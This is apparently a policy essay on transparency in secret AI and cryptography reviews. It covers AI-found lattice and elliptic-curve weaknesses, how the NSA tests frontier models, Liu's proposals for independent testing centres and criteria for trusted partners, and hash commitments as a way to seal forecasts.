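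The main result is a quantum attack on lattices built from k blocks of size n. Apart from some smaller factors, its running time is n raised to the power poly(k) × log n, where poly(k) is a polynomial in k. This worries mathematicians because making the blocks bigger adds far less protection against the new attack than against one that takes 2ⁿ steps. If we ignore k and take the running time to be n to the power log₂ n, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. With an attack that takes 2ⁿ steps, the number would rise from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

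But the American standards keep n at 256 and add security by increasing k, so the attack's main advantage doesn't apply to them directly. The panel estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the standards' smallest versions. The panel expects others to improve the attack and advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards.

Anthropic chose who saw the results early, but once it published them, anyone could check the panel's reasoning. A day later, Ryan (2026) also explained in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, estimated the same day that the attack would need at least billions of error-corrected quantum bits, according to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026). Existing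 machines have thousands of quantum bits.

On December 2 the government warned about other discoveries without naming the affected systems. In a joint statement, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA wrote that American AI companies had disclosed findings that affected some cryptography in current use but did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be true if the weaknesses are serious but hard to exploit for now.

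Some people assumed that the government meant the lattice papers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that this was unclear, but noted that the NSA had not changed its advice on the lattice-based standards. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the findings were unrelated to the papers. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when".

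Meanwhile, outsiders looked for clues in a list from the NSA. The agency had told operators of national security systems to search for certain methods, including most elliptic curves, a kind of mathematics behind much web encryption. One cryptographer inferred from the list that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. The security firm Bitsight read the list as an inventory, not a claim that any method was broken. Matishak and Martin point out that none of the listed methods were approved for national security systems anyway, which supports Bitsight's reading. On December 3, however, Google announced that from March 2027 its Chrome browser would stop trusting certificate authorities that use one common 256-bit curve. That is another clue, but it doesn't settle whether the curves are broken.

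| Question | Lattice papers | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems are affected? | Certain structured lattices, with no practical break of the US standards | Unnamed, but not the US post-quantum standards |
| How does the attack work? | Published | Withheld |
| Who judged the danger? | An outside panel, then anyone interested | The two companies and US officials |

The uncertainty may have lowered the price of Bitcoin, whose signatures rely on elliptic curves. By the afternoon of December 5, the price was more than 25 percent below its December 1 close, according to The Rupture Brief, though investors may have had other reasons to sell.

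The case for withholding the method is strong. A company can often repair a software flaw with an update, but if the mathematics is weak, every system that uses it has to replace it, which can take years. That reason hardly justifies withholding the fact that the discoveries were separate from Anthropic's papers. Officials could have included that in the first announcement and spared readers three days of confusion.

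The advice to switch to post-quantum methods holds whichever guess is right, because large quantum computers would break many existing systems. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that some experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly. How quickly they should move does depend on what the government is keeping secret. Trump's June order on cryptography gives agencies until 2030 to protect the keys of their most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by mid-2027, and a hospital's technical staff can't tell which date to follow.

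The Cryptography Incident Review Group also asked AI companies to disclose which attacks they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent. Reports of failed attacks help people choose replacement systems, and usually help attackers less than reports of successful ones. In their joint statement, the companies vouched for the post-quantum standards but did not describe how hard they had tried to break them.

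### Leaks

Leaks can give outsiders information they can't work out for themselves. People familiar with the text of the White House framework described it to journalists, which is how the public learned that it excluded open models.

Anyone who leaks classified information takes a serious legal risk. Offences under the Espionage Act of 1917 can carry ten years in prison each, and American courts have not accepted the defence that a disclosure served the public interest. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, was sentenced in 2018 to more than five years in prison for sending one classified report to a news outlet. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 has no public-interest defence either.

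Few officials would risk disclosing classified information over a technical mistake. Revealing illegal surveillance can bring headlines and perhaps an investigation, but a reporter may have little interest in a test that allows too few attempts. The official would also have to explain the test, which might help the developers and attackers it is meant to catch.

Leaks can mislead people about what is wrong with a secret program. Suppose an agency's files contain 10 scandals and 100 honest errors, and employees leak 20 percent of the scandals but only 1 percent of the errors. On average, the public would hear of two scandals and one error. A reader would reasonably conclude that misconduct was the bigger problem, although errors were ten times as common.

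### What officials could publish

Officials can disclose enough for critics to evaluate a strategy while keeping the sensitive parts secret. Trump's order on frontier models requires little such disclosure. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects that it requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, points out that the order also does not specify which factors will determine the threshold.

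The NSA could publish those factors and its testing procedure without revealing the threshold or the tasks. It might disclose that each model gets 20 attempts per task, that testers switch off its safeguards, and that they count the cost of a successful attack. These facts would not help a developer train a model for the test, but a university researcher could use them to argue that 20 attempts are too few or that the testers should give the model better tools.

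Yearly totals would show whether the threshold distinguishes between models. If officials reviewed 24 models and placed none above it, either the models were fairly harmless or the threshold was too high. If they placed 23 above it, the threshold would not help them decide which models deserved most attention. Officials could also publish the longest wait for an answer and the number of developers who disputed a result. In a year with only two reviews, a total might reveal one company's result, so officials could combine several years. The intelligence agencies set a precedent in 2014, when they began publishing yearly counts of surveillance orders and targets.

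An unclassified summary would tell outsiders more, but the officials writing it could pick the most flattering facts. A form with fixed questions would make that harder. Before a test starts, officials could commit to reporting the model's version, the number of attempts, the state of the model's safeguards and the main weakness of the test method. They could black out an answer if necessary, but readers would still see which one was missing.

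Officials can also replace the ten-year default for declassification with an earlier date or event. For a hacking test, that event could be the day the agency stops using the tasks. The threshold could become public once an open model passes it, since anyone could then download a model that dangerous.

An early date is harder to justify for the undisclosed weaknesses in cryptography. The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. If the companies published their method as soon as everyone had switched systems, a foreign agency could use it on messages it had recorded years before. The right date depends on how long the old messages remain sensitive, which may be much longer than the switch takes.

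### The October proposals

In a memo on Trump's order, published by the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026, Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposed two changes to the review process. She reads the order as letting the NSA director both set the threshold and decide which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch an error. She also objects that there are no published criteria for trusted partners.

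She proposes fixing the testing by handing it to federally funded research centres, nonprofit institutions that work mainly for government sponsors. A developer would give its model to a centre such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The centre would run the classified tests in a secure facility, keep full logs, and report whether the model exceeded each standard, fell short of it or gave an unclear result. The NSA director would still make the final decision.

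Liu also addresses several objections in the memo. The extra step would take time, but the centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff. She estimates that 15 to 30 evaluations in the first year would cost $30 million to $75 million, or between $1 million and $5 million each. She doubts that CAISI, which might seem the more obvious choice, has enough staff to finish reviews within 30 days, and officials want to keep the authority inside the national security agencies. The Government Accountability Office has criticised the oversight and noncompetitive contracts of research centres like these, but Liu replies that such problems do little to reduce their technical ability.

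The centres' independence is a bigger problem. They don't depend on AI developers for money, but the defence department, which includes the NSA, sponsors the ones Liu has in mind. She concedes that they are "not perfectly insulated", and a centre that embarrassed the NSA might worry about its next assignment.

The plan could also leave a bad test in place. If the NSA's rules allowed one attempt per task, a centre could follow them and still report that a dangerous model fell short of the threshold. The required report covers the method and the model's limitations, so a careful evaluator might mention the problem. But ordering each centre to assess the test as well as the model would be safer.

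Liu's proposal on trusted partners would do more for people without clearances. NIST would publish draft criteria for choosing partners, take public comments, and issue a final version. The Federation of American Scientists lists possible requirements such as a specific job in protecting critical infrastructure, good security, and logs of how the partner uses the model. A business relationship with the developer would not disqualify a candidate, but could not be the reason for choosing it. The drafting would cost about $2.5 million.

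Liu cites an earlier government program, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, as a warning. CISA set it up in 2021 without clear public criteria for membership, and its first members were mostly large technology and security companies. CISA's own advisers later told it to explain how organisations could join.

One of her suggested criteria would be hard to apply because it requires a partner's commercial advantage to match the public benefit of its early access, and nobody has a reliable way to measure either. She also wanted the criteria in place before officials chose any partners, but her proposal came after they had started naming them in June. Officials could still apply the criteria to those partners in the periodic reassessments she wants.

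### Sealed predictions

Officials could also build a public record of their judgement without revealing their forecasts early. Suppose that in January 2027 an agency learns from a spy that a Chinese developer is about to release a strong open model. The agency writes this forecast: "By June 30, 2027, an open Chinese model will complete the 32-step simulated attack in at least five of ten attempts. Probability: 70 percent." Publishing the forecast immediately might alert the developer to the spy.

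The agency can instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the sentence. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of almost any length into a 64-character string. The same text always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives an entirely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, so the agency can't rewrite its forecast later without being caught.

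The forecast alone is too easy to guess. A foreign analyst who suspected its general form could try every whole percentage from 0 to 100, twelve possible months and ten possible numbers of successful attempts, which makes 101 × 12 × 10 = 12,120 sentences. A laptop could compute all their fingerprints in less than a second, and a match would reveal the forecast. Trying a thousand different wordings would raise the total to only about 12 million sentences.

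The agency therefore generates a secret random string r of 256 bits, puts it in front of the forecast m, and publishes the fingerprint of the two together, H(r ‖ m). The analyst would now have to guess r as well, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. In July 2027 the agency publishes r and m, and anyone can recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the one from January. The agency needs a new r for each forecast, because r is no longer secret once it is published.

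Padding doesn't stop the agency from sealing many forecasts and opening only the good ones. Ten yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists of answers. An agency that sealed all of them could later open only the correct list and appear to have predicted every answer.

An agency that seals its forecasts could later open only the ones that proved right. To prevent this, it has to publish how many it has sealed. It should also number them, attach each to a broadly described question, allow only one per question for each date, and announce when it will open them. Outsiders can then treat any forecast still sealed after that time as a failure.

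Suppose an agency seals 40 forecasts, each giving an event an 80 percent chance, and half of the events happen. On the Brier score, where lower is better, each forecast scores 0.04 if its event happened and 0.64 if it didn't, for an average of 0.34. If the agency opens only the 20 successful forecasts, its average appears to be 0.04. But if outsiders give each unopened forecast the worst possible score of 1, the average becomes 0.52, so the agency does better by opening all 40 and scoring 0.34.

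If a forecast is still too sensitive to unseal on schedule, an inspector general could check the sealed text in private and publish only the forecast's score. Readers would have to trust the inspector general, but not the forecasters.

AI companies could use the same method for dates. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had "promptly" reported the weaknesses in cryptography, but they are withholding the exact timeline and did not mention a sealed copy of it. If they published a padded fingerprint of the timeline now, and revealed the timeline and padding after the move to new cryptographic methods, outsiders could judge how prompt the report was and be sure that neither company had changed the dates in the meantime.
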